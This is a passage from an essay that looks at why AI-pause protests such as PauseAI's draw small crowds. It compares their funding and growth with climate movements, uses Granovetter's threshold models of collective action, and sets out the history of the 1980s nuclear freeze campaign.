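| 350.org, 2009 | 1 to 2 years | $2.1 million | – | About 5,200 local events |
| People's Climate March, 2014 | 350.org was 6 | – | Spread over many partner groups | 311,000 to 400,000 |
| Sunrise Movement, 2018 | 1 to 2 years | – | – | About 1,000 |
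| PauseAI, 2026 | 3 years | Under $0.2 million on average; at least $0.3 million by 2026 | Executive team and several country organisers | 500 to 1,000 |
| PauseAI US, 2026 | About 3 years | $0.44 million | 3 | – |
| Pull the Plug, 2026 | – | – | 5 | Hundreds, with partner groups |

Before it was two years old, 350.org was spending more than ten times what PauseAI spends on average, enough for about 21 organisers at $100,000 each. PauseAI and PauseAI US together can afford six or seven at that rate.

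Step It Up was no richer than PauseAI, which makes it harder to blame small AI protests on a lack of money. But its organisers had resources that PauseAI lacks, and the most important were probably on campuses. The Middlebury Campus' *Students aid D.C. green lobby* (2007) reports that about 5,000 students attended a climate conference near Washington in November 2007. Middlebury alone sent more than 190 students to the next one in 2009, according to Middlebury College's *Nearly 200 students head to D.C. for climate action events* (2009). Students who had attended with dozens of classmates came home knowing whom to invite to a protest. PauseAI's London conference in 2026 drew 107 people.

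The climate groups could also draw on older organisations. By 2009 the Sierra Club was more than a century old, and American environmental groups had over 12 million members. An organiser could ask a local branch to email its members instead of building her own list. AI safety has research institutes and university reading groups, but no organisation with millions of members who joined because they cared about the issue. Pull the Plug tried to draw on Extinction Rebellion's membership in December 2026, with little success.

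Climate campaigners also benefited from public familiarity with their issue. By 2007 Americans had been hearing about global warming for almost 20 years, and McKibben had been writing about it for most of that time. PauseAI began within months of ChatGPT's release, when many people had only just started to think about the dangers of AI. AI protests look much less disappointing when compared by the age of the issue rather than the age of the organisation. The climate march in Vermont drew a thousand people nearly two decades after the first prominent warnings, and PauseAI may have matched that crowd in three and a half years.

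This familiarity came partly from the insiders, the scientists, lobbyists and large environmental groups who had spent years keeping climate change in the news. Step It Up benefited from their work without paying for it. Spending on AI safety research and communications may likewise help future protesters, even though little of it goes to them now.

PauseAI could try Step It Up's method without a large grant, because it already has a list of at least 20,000 people who signed up in September 2026. It could ask each of them to hold a small event in their town on the same Saturday. If one in a hundred agreed, there would be at least 200 events. If almost nobody agreed, more money for central staff would be unlikely to bring many people to a march.

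## How quickly do young protest movements grow?

Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, grew from one striker to about 1.6 million in seven months. Extinction Rebellion drew more than 1,000 people to its launch, at least as many as PauseAI gathered after three and a half years. AI protests look slow beside these two, but people remember both movements because they grew, and both could build on years of earlier climate campaigning.

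### From one striker to 1.6 million

On 20 August 2018 Greta Thunberg, who was 15, sat down alone outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. She repeated this every school day for three weeks and then every Friday, and students in other countries copied her. By the organisers' count, which Worldmapper reproduces, at least 1.6 million people went on strike in the week of 15 March 2019. Turnout had grown from one person to 1.6 million in 207 days, which is between 20 and 21 doublings, or on average one about every ten days.

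This rate exaggerates how quickly crowds grew, because it compares one protest with the combined turnout of more than 2,000. The average strike that March drew 600 to 800 people, roughly the size of PauseAI's London march in November 2026. More than half of the doublings came from adding places rather than drawing bigger crowds. Fridays for Future listed 359 events a week before the strike and 2,700 on the day, though some local organisers may have registered late.

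Crowds in Stockholm, Thunberg's own city, stayed small for most of this time. Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues (2019) report in *Protest for a future* that the weekly strikes there attracted a couple of hundred people at most. One of the main organisers hoped for more than 1,000 on 15 March but expected fewer. Between 3,000 and 5,000 came to the main event, in the rain. A week earlier, someone looking only at Stockholm's head counts could reasonably have concluded that the movement had stalled there.

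The ten-day doubling did not last. In Germany, turnout rose from about 300,000 in March to 1.4 million in September, according to Clean Energy Wire's *“Fridays for Future” strikes have expanded far beyond just students*. Turnout therefore doubled every 12 weeks on average, even though the organisers had begun inviting adults. Some local movements shrank. School strikes in Brussels grew from 3,000 people on 10 January 2019 to 35,000 two weeks later, but only about 1,000 came on 11 April.

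### Who brought the students?

Wahlström and colleagues surveyed protesters in 13 European cities on 15 March. They picked people at regular intervals through each crowd so that interviewers could not choose whoever looked friendly. They received 1,905 replies, with response rates ranging from 12% in Amsterdam to 30% in Stockholm. In Stockholm, teenagers replied less often than older protesters, so the results are approximate.

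| | School students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody personally asked them to come | 33% | 23% |
| They asked somebody else to come | 72% | 56% |
| They came alone | Under 3% | About 20% |
| They belonged or gave money to an environmental group | 10% | 35% |

Most of the recruiters were unpaid teenagers. Of the students who were personally invited, 70% were invited by a friend and half by a schoolmate, but only 17% by a teacher. Two-thirds of the people who recruited others had not been asked themselves. The demonstration was the first for 38% of the students, compared with about 10% of the people at a typical protest.

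These results are some evidence against the version of the investment explanation in which large crowds require large budgets. Fridays for Future describes its members as "all volunteers", and the students mostly recruited one another. But school gave them access to potential recruits that they would otherwise have had to pay for. A school gathers hundreds of people of the same age in one building five days a week, so one keen student can invite a whole class in a morning. Campaigners against AI have no similar place to find sympathisers.

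The strikers also had more experience with the issue than with protesting. Uppsala University's *New report reveals who the climate strikers are* (2019) states that most of the Stockholm demonstrators were already involved with climate change in some way. Sweden had seen several waves of climate protest since 2006, and around 785,000 people worldwide had joined climate marches in November 2015. Measuring the movement's growth from one striker therefore leaves out the climate activism that came before it.

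### Did Extinction Rebellion's money come before its crowds?

Extinction Rebellion began with a rally in London's Parliament Square on 31 October 2018. More than 1,000 people attended and occupied the road, according to the blog entry *Extinction Rebellion* (2021). The group grew out of an existing activist network, Rising Up!, which helps explain the size of its first rally.

Extinction Rebellion held long, disruptive protests in London in April and October 2019. HuffPost UK's *How Extinction Rebellion Is Funded* reported that police had made more than 1,200 arrests by the sixth day of the October protests. There is no good head count for October, but the organisers budgeted to feed 20,000 people a day. If that many came, participation had doubled about every eleven weeks since the group's launch. If only 5,000 came, it had doubled about every five months, a rate within the range of estimates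 for PauseAI's London protests since 2025.

Extinction Rebellion UK had much more money than PauseAI UK has. It raised £350,000 around the April protests and spent £860,000 between March and September, according to Left Foot Forward's *Scale of Extinction Rebellion's fundraising effort revealed* (2019). It spent an average of over £120,000 a month, which is more than PauseAI UK spends in a year. Little of this money went on paying activists. Volunteers' living expenses came to £72,449 from March to June, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *READ ALL ABOUT IT*. The October budget included £300,000 for stages, toilets, power, sound equipment and food, and £200,000 for art and protest materials.

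The band Radiohead gave the group £300,000 and the Climate Emergency Fund gave more than £320,000, together equal to over 70% of its spending from March to September. Small donors became more important in October, when more than 8,500 people gave over £500,000 in ten days, with a median gift of £20. After police raided a building where activists had stored supplies, the finance coordinator emailed supporters, who gave £100,000 in 12 hours.

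The Climate Emergency Fund, an American non-profit that pays for disruptive climate protest, could not have caused Extinction Rebellion's early growth, because it launched in July 2019, after the April protests. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Aileen Getty and Rory Kennedy Lead New Climate Fund to Support Activists* (2019) reported that it started with $600,000 in pledges. Most of this came from Getty, an heiress to an oil fortune. In its launch statement, the Climate Emergency Fund (2019) praised existing climate protesters and argued that they needed funding. One of its founders later told Stanford Social Innovation Review that Extinction Rebellion's results in Parliament had impressed her. The fund's money therefore came after the movement's first successes, as donations to 350.org had a decade earlier, but it probably helped to make the October protests larger.

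The fund has since backed groups from their founding. It provided about 90% of the first-year funding for Just Stop Oil, the British group that blocked the M25, so one donor can create a well-known protest group. But Just Stop Oil became famous for stunts by a few people, such as throwing soup over the glass protecting a Van Gogh painting, not for big marches. The fund credits its grantees with 5% of all media coverage of climate change. If that is right, they succeeded at getting attention, whether or not the coverage brought anyone to a march.

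The Climate Emergency Fund is small by the standards of AI safety funding. InfluenceWatch's *Climate Emergency Fund* lists total expenses of $840,423 for 2019, and the fund now awards about $4 million a year. Even in 2019, its funding for Extinction Rebellion was worth about $400,000, close to what PauseAI US spends in a year.

### How similar publics can produce very different crowds

Protest can surge without a sudden change in what people want, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of other people who must act before that person will. He used riots as his example because joining a riot becomes safer as it grows, but the model also applies to strikes, voting and leaving a boring lecture.

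In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, one person has a threshold of 0 and will act alone, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

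For large crowds the process follows a simple equation. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the crowd stops growing when it reaches a share *r* for which *F*(*r*) = *r*. At that point, everyone whose threshold has been met is already taking part.

The table gives results for five crowds of 100 people. The crowd in which everybody has a threshold of 1 comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), and the other four come from Granovetter.

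| Thresholds | Average threshold | Number who act |
|---|---|---|
| One person at each number from 0 to 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| The same, with one threshold raised from 1 to 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| Everyone at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation just under 12.2 | 25 | About 6 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation just over 12.2 | 25 | Nearly 100 |

In the most willing crowd, everyone would gladly go second, but nothing happens because nobody will go first. The two crowds with bell curves have the same average and almost the same spread, so a poll of average opinion would find no difference between them, yet one produces about 16 times as many rioters as the other.

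Chance can have the same effect. Suppose that thresholds in a city are spread evenly and that 100 random residents gather. Granovetter calculated a 37% chance that nobody would go first and a 14% chance that one person would act alone. More than half of such gatherings would come to almost nothing, although the right mix of 100 residents would all join in. Even if one person always acts, the chance that they set off all 99 others is only 1 in 100, according to the formula in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026). Having plenty of people with low thresholds is not enough, because somebody must be ready to join at each size the crowd reaches.

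The real strikes of March 2019 varied just as widely. About 800 people demonstrated in Manchester and at least 30,000 in Brussels, on the same day and with the same tactic, though Brussels has only about twice Manchester's population. Nobody measured whether people in Brussels cared more, but it is hard to believe they cared 20 times as much per person. There had been weekly strikes in Brussels since January, so students there had already seen thousands of others take part.

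This weakens the simplest argument for the demand explanation, that few people march against AI because few want to. It also shows how a small investment could matter. In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, one paid organiser joining in would bring the number to two, and the other 99 people would follow. But if everyone except the first person had a threshold of 50 or more, even eleven organisers would draw in nobody else.

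### Do people join because others do?

One test of the theory comes from Spain, where mass protests broke out in May 2011. *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network* (2011) examined when social media users began posting about the protests and what share of their contacts had already done so. These shares, the users' thresholds, were spread fairly evenly, much as in Granovetter's first example, but with extra users at zero and at one half. Only about 10% of the users had posted before the first big demonstration. However, posting is much easier than marching, and people who follow one another may post at the same time because they have read the same news.

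An experiment in Germany found the opposite of what the threshold model predicts. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne before the climate strike of 20 September 2019. The researchers asked participants how many of the others in the study would go, gave a random subset information that changed their estimates, and later asked participants whether they had gone. Each extra percentage point of expected turnout made the average person 0.67 percentage points less likely to attend. Participants seem to have treated higher expected turnout as a reason to stay at home, as Olson's free-rider argument predicts.

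The participants expected 25% of the group to attend, and 11% later said they had attended. They were volunteers on a market research panel, and the strikes were already famous by then. A person may feel unneeded at a protest of a million people but worry about looking foolish at one of 20. The researchers also asked about strangers taking the same survey, not about friends.

Friends may influence people's decisions to join more than strangers do. Granovetter gives the example of a man in a crowd of 100 who will join a riot once half the crowd has. When 48 people have joined, he stays out. But if he counts each friend twice, and 15 of his 20 friends are among the 48, the count becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. This fits the school strikes, where hardly any students came alone. In Granovetter's simulations, however, friendship rarely got the stalled crowd beyond five or ten rioters,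 and it often stopped the growth of the crowd that everybody would otherwise have joined.

Macy and Evtushenko instead question whether small gaps between people's thresholds hold back large publics. In their simulations, people sometimes acted at random, joining before their threshold was reached or failing to join afterwards. When thresholds followed a bell curve at Granovetter's tipping point, only a quarter of crowds of 100 took off if everyone behaved predictably. With a little randomness, all of them did, because somebody eventually joined early and bridged the gap. Crowds of 1,000 took off even faster.

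If Britain worked like this, a public nearly ready to march against AI would not have stayed at home for three and a half years, so the small crowds would be good evidence of weak demand. But the simulated people always know how many others are taking part, and quite a lot of them act at random. In one version, each person had a 3% chance of doing the opposite of what their threshold implied. In Britain, 3% of adults is more than 1.5 million people, many times more than have ever marched about AI.

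### Famous movements are a biased sample

Fridays for Future grew unusually large, so it is a poor benchmark for a new group like PauseAI. It is hard to find out how quickly a typical protest group grows, because groups that never grow leave few records.

Suppose 1,024 protest groups each start with ten people, and every month each group has an even chance of doubling or closing. After ten months, one group would probably remain, with 10,240 members. It would have doubled ten times in a row, and people would credit its leader's charisma or its clever slogan. But its success would be entirely due to luck, and the total number of protesters would be the same as at the start.

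The school strikes started slowly in many places. Alexandria Villaseñor began striking outside the United Nations in New York in December 2018, and nine weeks passed before other students joined her. In Moscow, where the authorities restrict protest, Arshak Makichyan was still striking alone after the global strike in March 2019. That strike drew about 130 people in Tokyo, one of the largest cities in the world. Strikers in all three cities shared a cause and a tactic, and had the same famous example to follow.

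Other campaigns from those months faded, showing that rapid growth does not guarantee a lasting organisation. Earth Strike, which began on Reddit in November 2018, called a worldwide general strike for 27 September 2019. About two million people joined climate protests that day, but no general strike took place. The UK Student Climate Network, launched by teenagers in December 2018, helped bring tens of thousands of British students onto the streets within four months, but it disbanded in 2020.

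### Do big protests need years of small ones?

Some pause campaigners defend their small protests as the only way to get to big ones. Critics answer that many large protests didn't start with small ones, and that a movement that hasn't grown much after many months probably won't.

The Women's March is a good example for the critics because it wasn't preceded by years of smaller Women's Marches. A retired lawyer in Hawaii suggested it on Facebook after Donald Trump's election in November 2016, and about ten weeks later several million people marched across the United States. But experienced organisers soon took over the planning, and hundreds of organisations became partners, including Planned Parenthood, which had supporters nationwide. The No Kings protests against Trump in 2025 also drew millions, with the help of Indivisible, a network of local groups that dated from his first term.

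Both sides are therefore partly right. A large protest doesn't need years of small protests by the same group, but it usually needs people who already know how to organise and reach one another. Extinction Rebellion had Rising Up!, and the students had their schools. Small protests build such a network slowly, but they may be one of the few options for a group without access to an existing one. They can also go on for years without building a network if the same 30 people turn up each time.

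San Francisco is a counterexample to the critics' rule about stalled movements, because a larger crowd turned out there after years of flat attendance. An organiser of PauseAI's protests in the city once described attendance as roughly constant, at 25 to 40 people. In March 2026, nearly 200 people marched there with Stop the AI Race. A different group called that march, so it does not prove that the earlier protests helped.

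### Are three and a half years of small protests unusual?

The answer depends on when the clock starts. The table shows how long four campaigns took to draw about 1,000 people to one place.

| Campaign | Time taken | What it could build on |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction Rebellion | None: more than 1,000 came to the launch | Rising Up! and decades of environmental campaigning |
| Fridays for Future in Stockholm | Under seven months | Schools, and Swedish climate protests since 2006 |
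| American climate campaigners | Nearly 20 years after the first prominent warnings | Environmental groups with millions of members |
| PauseAI | Three and a half years, if the higher count is right | Research institutes and reading groups |

PauseAI has grown much more slowly than the two famous groups of 2018. It has grown faster than the American climate campaigners did, even counting from 2014, when Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. A cause with neither a large membership nor a ready-made place to recruit normally draws small crowds for a few years, so those crowds alone are poor evidence that the public does not care.

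The autumn of 2026 is better evidence, because by then PauseAI had a list of supporters, trained activists and a frightening story in the news. The fast movements used such moments within weeks. The Brussels strikes grew more than tenfold in a fortnight, and the London school strike grew from 12 people in December 2018 to about 20,000 in March 2019. Even by the higher count, PauseAI's London march only slightly more than tripled between February and November, despite the September warnings. PauseAI's newness can explain why it was small in 2024, but it explains the size of the November 2026 crowd less well.

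## How did the nuclear freeze campaign grow so large so quickly?

In November 1980, voters in 59 Massachusetts towns backed a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop adding to their nuclear weapons. Nineteen months later, at least 750,000 people marched in New York against the arms race. Large donors mostly arrived after the campaign had started to grow, but older peace groups with paid staff helped it from the beginning.

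### A halt on both sides

The nuclear freeze campaign wanted the US and Soviet governments to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement that each could verify. Both could keep the weapons they already had. This makes the freeze the closest precedent for an AI pause, which would also stop rivals from building something more dangerous but let them keep what they have. Stop the AI Race similarly demands that every big AI company commit to a pause if the others do.

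Randall Forsberg, a disarmament researcher, wrote the freeze proposal. *Calling to Halt*, a book chapter by the historian Bradford Martin, describes how she began as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on a nuclear test ban had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. She wondered why they had not settled on five.

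American peace groups were already calling on the United States to stop building nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that in December 1979 Forsberg urged them to demand that the Soviet Union stop too, because then "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". Her institute and three older peace groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980.

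### From town ballots to Central Park

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Ballot in western Massachusetts | Passed in 59 of 62 towns |
| March 1981 | Town meetings in Vermont and New Hampshire | Passed in 16 towns |
| March 1981 | First national conference, in Washington | A national strategy and, later, a head office in St. Louis |
| March 1982 | Town meetings in Vermont | Passed in 159 of 180 |
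| 12 June 1982 | March and rally in New York | 750,000 to nearly a million people |
| Autumn 1982 | Referendums in ten states, Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties | Won in nine states and all but three of the other places |
| May 1983 | Non-binding resolution in the House of Representatives | Passed, but a similar one failed in the Senate |

Forsberg's strategy left electoral politics until last and did not include the ballot in western Massachusetts. According to Wittner, the movement's leaders were dismayed that local enthusiasts had put the question to a vote so early. Randy Kehler, who worked for a local peace centre, recalled in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that he began organising the ballot in January 1980, three months before Forsberg's "Call" came out. His group first called the idea a "moratorium" and later switched to "freeze" because it was a better word.

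Martin puts the New York crowd at about 750,000, and Wittner at nearly a million. Both call the event the largest political rally in American history up to then. Established peace groups organised it to coincide with a United Nations session on disarmament. Bruce Springsteen and James Taylor performed, so some people may have come mainly for the music.

The campaign's supporters sometimes exaggerate how many people voted in the autumn referendums. *Framing Matters* (Common Dreams, 2012) says a third of the American electorate took part, but that is roughly the share of voters who lived where the question was on the ballot. About 18 million people, or one adult in nine, voted on it, which is still a very large number for a campaign less than three years old.

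### Did opinion change before the crowds came?

In six polls in 1982 and five in 1983, an average of 72% of Americans supported a freeze and 20% opposed it. Wittner cites no polls from before 1982, so the best early evidence is the Massachusetts ballot, where 60% of voters backed the freeze. Two years later, it won 60% of the 18 million votes cast on it across the country.

The two results are not strictly comparable, because western Massachusetts may have been friendlier to the idea than the rest of the country. But the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation that helped run the ballot, reports that the freeze won even in districts that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day. A majority would probably have supported the freeze before the campaign had a national office. Between the two votes, the number of people taking part grew far more than the share who supported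 the freeze.

That majority's support was conditional. A New York Times/CBS poll also found 72% in favour, but the figures roughly reversed when people were asked about a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union ahead. According to Martin, movement leaders thought their support was "a mile wide and an inch deep". Someone looking only at these polls in 1981 could have argued that public demand was weak, as people now do about AI.

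The rally could be huge even though support was soft, because only a small minority of supporters had to attend. The United States had roughly 170 million adults in 1982. If 72% of them favoured a freeze, the 750,000 marchers were about one in 160 supporters. At the same rate, a country with 25 million supporters of an AI pause would see more than 150,000 people march.

The comparison assumes that the 25 million for AI include as many intensely worried people as the freeze's supporters did, which may not be true. Americans had lived with the threat of nuclear war for over 30 years, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Protest Movements*, millions of them became convinced in the early 1980s that their lives were in danger.

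### Who paid for the freeze?

The campaign's founders struggled to raise money at first. *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (Kleidman, 1994) reports that they raised enough from peace groups and other supporters to hire a small staff. Foundations and wealthy individuals became major donors only after the campaign had taken off. The campaign's national budget then rose to $1.3 million a year in 1984 dollars, or about $4 million today, and its national staff grew to 25. State and local groups hired another 55 people.

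Four million dollars is about six times what PauseAI and PauseAI US spend together, but only slightly more than the $3.5 million a year that PauseAI's most ambitious plan would cost.

Kleidman, a sociologist who had been active in the freeze campaign, compared it with two earlier American peace campaigns, one to keep the United States neutral before the Second World War and one, led by the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), to ban nuclear tests. The last column below shows each yearly budget divided by the number of volunteers.

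| Campaign | Yearly budget (1984 dollars) | Paid staff | Local chapters | Volunteers | Budget per volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Peace Campaign, 1936–37 | Almost $2 million | 200 | Almost 1,700, most with one or two people | 3,000–4,000 | $500–$670 |
| SANE, 1957–63 | $760,000 at most | 12 at most | 175 | 4,000–7,000 | $110–$190 |
| Nuclear freeze, 1979–86 | $1.3 million | 25 national, 55 local | 1,800 | 45,000–72,000 | $18–$29 |

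The richest campaign had the fewest volunteers. Its leaders spent its money, which came mostly from wealthy Quaker families, on lobbying, publicity and speaking tours, and did not try to recruit large numbers of activists. The freeze's national office saw its main job as helping local groups. It sent them materials, trained their members and employed two organisers who travelled full-time. The freeze's budget in the table is a little too low because it leaves out the wages of the 55 local staff. Even so, a funder who wanted more volunteers would learn more from how these campaigns used their money than from how much they spent.

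The freeze campaign also benefited from decades of earlier investment in organising, though it began without much money of its own. Kehler had already organised referendums against nuclear power plants, and his main partner in the 1980 ballot campaign, Frances Crowe, worked from the AFSC's local office. American peace groups had employed professional staff since the First World War, even through long periods when hardly anyone marched.

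Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant* puts a handful of large donors "at the heart" of the movement. It reports that the Ford Foundation and two Rockefeller funds spent about $7 million building up anti-nuclear groups between 1974 and 1982. A new foundation, the Ploughshares Fund, began coordinating donations to peace groups in 1981.

Seven million dollars over nine years is less than $800,000 a year from three foundations combined, spread over many groups. It may have kept some of those groups running until the freeze campaign began. But Philanthropy Roundtable gives no evidence that the money started the campaign, and it gets a basic fact wrong by describing the referendums as declarations of "nuclear-free zones".

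Other evidence suggests that most large foundations came late. *Professionals, Homemakers, and Moral Witnesses* (2025), a study of public grant records, finds that foundations have typically funded the movement against nuclear weapons only after political opportunities had opened. The MacArthur Foundation set up its peace and security programme in 1984, two years after the New York rally. Its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* says the aim was to encourage independent research. According to the John Merck Fund's *Disarmament Grantmaking*, the fund began its grants in 1986, initially to think tanks, including Forsberg's institute. Like AI safety funders, both preferred research to organising, at least at first.

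In California, early funding helped the campaign grow. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman, paid for media consultants and direct mail, and the campaign collected more than 700,000 signatures, about twice the number needed to get on the ballot. Willens also removed a call to spend the savings on social programmes, which polls suggested could lose the measure close to 10% of voters. It passed by 52% to 48%, so the original wording might well have lost.

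### Was it Reagan or the organisers?

Kehler began work on the freeze campaign a year before Reagan took office in January 1981, so the Reagan administration's remarks about nuclear war can't have started it. *The American Peace Movements*, from culture-of-peace.info, points to causes from Jimmy Carter's presidency, including the Senate's failure to ratify an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Members of Reagan's administration later frightened people by speaking openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said that NATO's plans included the option of exploding a warhead as a "demonstration".

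The best evidence for fear as a cause comes from Europe. In 1981 and 1982, hundreds of thousands of people rallied in Bonn, London, Paris, Rome and Amsterdam, without any freeze ballots beforehand. They faced new American missiles, as did the Dutch marchers in The Hague in 1983. When researchers asked members of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) why they had joined, many answered "Thatcher" or "Reagan".

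The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) had 9,000 members in 1980, before its surge, so people in Britain who feared nuclear war already had a group to join. Its membership passed 100,000 in 1985, doubling about every 17 months. By most estimates, PauseAI's marches have grown much faster, but CND's surge began with thousands of members.

In the United States, fear and organising increased together. Sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire passed the freeze in March 1981, and 159 towns in Vermont alone passed it a year later. Reagan was in office throughout the year between these votes, but that year also began with the campaign's first national conference. It is unclear how many towns voted on the question in 1981, so some of the increase may be due to activists putting it on more agendas.

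The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, gives more weight to politics than to activists' tactics. He argues that people mobilise against nuclear weapons when experts and politicians disagree, because those losing the argument inside government appeal to the public for help. The freeze fits this well, as its early endorsers included William Colby, a former CIA director, and George Kennan, an architect of American Cold War policy.

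But political conditions explain only part of the campaign's growth. In Kleidman's account, the two earlier peace campaigns also had a frightened public and a divided elite, yet the freeze attracted roughly ten times as many volunteers as either. Part of the gap is because SANE faced more suspicion of peace activists in the 1950s. Kleidman gives much of the credit to the freeze's local strategy, especially its ballots.

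Town ballots partly solved the free-rider problem that Olson described. One extra person in a crowd of 750,000 changes nothing, but in Northfield, Vermont, the freeze lost by a single vote, so one more supporter at the meeting could have tied the result. Voting also took little extra effort, since many residents would have been at the meeting anyway. In Cornwall, for example, the freeze was on the agenda between a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a car park.

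Ballots also gave volunteers something to do for months before the vote. In Massachusetts they collected signatures at supermarkets, showed films and held meetings in people's homes. After the 1980 result, activists elsewhere copied the idea. Nick Seidita, who started the California campaign with his wife Jo, remembered jumping from his chair when he heard the result.

A simple demand made all this easier. Some activists at the 1981 conference wanted to oppose American militarism in general, but the majority kept to the freeze to avoid putting off people who had never protested. Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class", and the organisers turned down office space offered by East Coast peace groups and chose St. Louis instead.

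Large organisations could therefore support the freeze at little risk. All the major American religious bodies except the fundamentalist ones endorsed it, as did 25 national unions, the main teachers' union and the American Nurses Association. Many of these groups had never taken a position on defence before. They could promote the freeze to millions of members, but most of the endorsements came after the early local victories and so cannot explain those victories.

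### Why did the campaign fade after 1983?

Hostility from the White House did not stop the campaign. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies that planned how to counter it. In October 1982, Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. In November, voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that voted on it that day. Reagan then blamed "foreign agents", but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed the movement. This makes Leicht's fear that accusations of fake support would ruin an AI movement look exaggerated, though the freeze had local volunteers all over the country, which made such accusations implausible.

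Politicians who claimed to agree with the freeze did more damage. Some conservatives in Congress proposed a "freeze" that would begin only after large reductions, and others wanted the United States to catch up with the Soviets first. The resolution the House passed in May 1983 applied only to weapons whose numbers both sides could verify, and allowed the United States to withdraw if talks on reductions failed. Within weeks, both houses voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. That March, Reagan had also announced a plan to shoot down missiles from space, which let him promise safety from nuclear weapons without a freeze.

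Meyer sees this as the normal end of such movements. Protest declines once governments seem able to manage the problem, even if they have not solved it, because marching no longer feels urgent. Kleidman adds that the campaign's staff turned their attention to Washington and let Democratic politicians take over its leadership. Martin blames the lack of a militant wing that could have pressed for more. One campaign is not enough to test these explanations properly, but Meyer's fits the polls best. Support for a freeze was as high in 1983 as in 1982, so a change of opinion about the policy does not explain why the movement faded.

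Reagan's re-election in 1984 weakened the campaign further. Donations from foundations and rich individuals dried up, and the national office could no longer do much for local groups. Many of these groups carried on because they were well established in their own towns, and some even grew. The national organisation merged with SANE in 1987 to form what is now called Peace Action.

### What did the freeze achieve?

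The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. An article in CounterPunch, a left-wing magazine, concludes that the campaign came to "less than nothing" because it made no demands on power. Wittner, by contrast, credits the campaign and its allies with helping to bring about the largest burst of nuclear disarmament in history.

Reagan's language changed quickly. In April 1982, soon after senators introduced a freeze resolution, he began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Both remarks suggest he was responding to public pressure.

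The campaign is harder to credit with the treaties that followed, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted disarmament himself. Wittner argues that Western peace activists had influenced Gorbachev, who met some of them and praised their ideas, but Gorbachev also had other reasons to negotiate, including the need to cut military spending. One contributor to *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an online discussion, put protesters' influence at 20–40% for Reagan's change of direction and only 5–15% for the later treaties. These numbers are guesses, but it makes sense to give the campaign more credit for Reagan's change of direction than for the treaties.

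### What do AI campaigners have in common with the freeze?

Pause campaigners make a similar demand and have similarly broad but soft support in polls. Experts are also divided, which Meyer considers important, as AI developers themselves called for a slowdown in September 2026. The same contributor to *Efficacy of AI Activism* was pessimistic about AI protests because few leading politicians supported a pause. This has become less true, as Abdul El-Sayed's call for a ban on superintelligent AI shows, but the freeze had much more political support. More than 370 city councils endorsed it, and the Democratic Party included it in its 1984 platform.

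A pause is also harder to ask for. The freeze needed the agreement of two governments, whereas an AI pause would have to bind several companies and at least two countries. Most Americans could vote to stop building warheads without giving up anything they used, but a pause would deny people better versions of tools they use every day. The freeze had less support where people had more to lose. In the South, support was strongest in poor states such as West Virginia, where the Pentagon spent little.

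The freeze campaign's biggest advantage over AI protest groups was the organisations that already existed. Forsberg could present her idea to a meeting of peace groups that had staff, members and years of practice. Churches and unions joined later. AI safety funders have not built a similar base. This supports the investment explanation, but it also implies that one large grant to PauseAI would not quickly match what the peace movement had built over 60 years.

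Pause campaigners could copy the freeze campaign's town ballots more cheaply. Each of PauseAI US's local groups could try to put a non-binding question about a pause to a town meeting or city council. The organisers would learn how many people were willing to spend their evenings collecting signatures, and whom to invite to the next march. Winning would not prove that voters cared much, since the freeze won even though its supporters did not feel strongly about it.

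## Which other issues worry many people but bring few onto the streets?

Almost two-thirds of Americans call the federal budget deficit a very big problem, but the largest known crowd for a youth campaign about the national debt was about 80 people. The campaign's backers had far more money than any AI protest group, so the small turnout over the debt is the hardest to explain by low investment in organising. Government surveillance also worried many Americans, but the biggest protest against it drew a few thousand at most. In Europe, opponents of genetically modified food won a near-ban without large marches, so turnout can be a poor guide to what the public wants.

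### A billion dollars against the national debt

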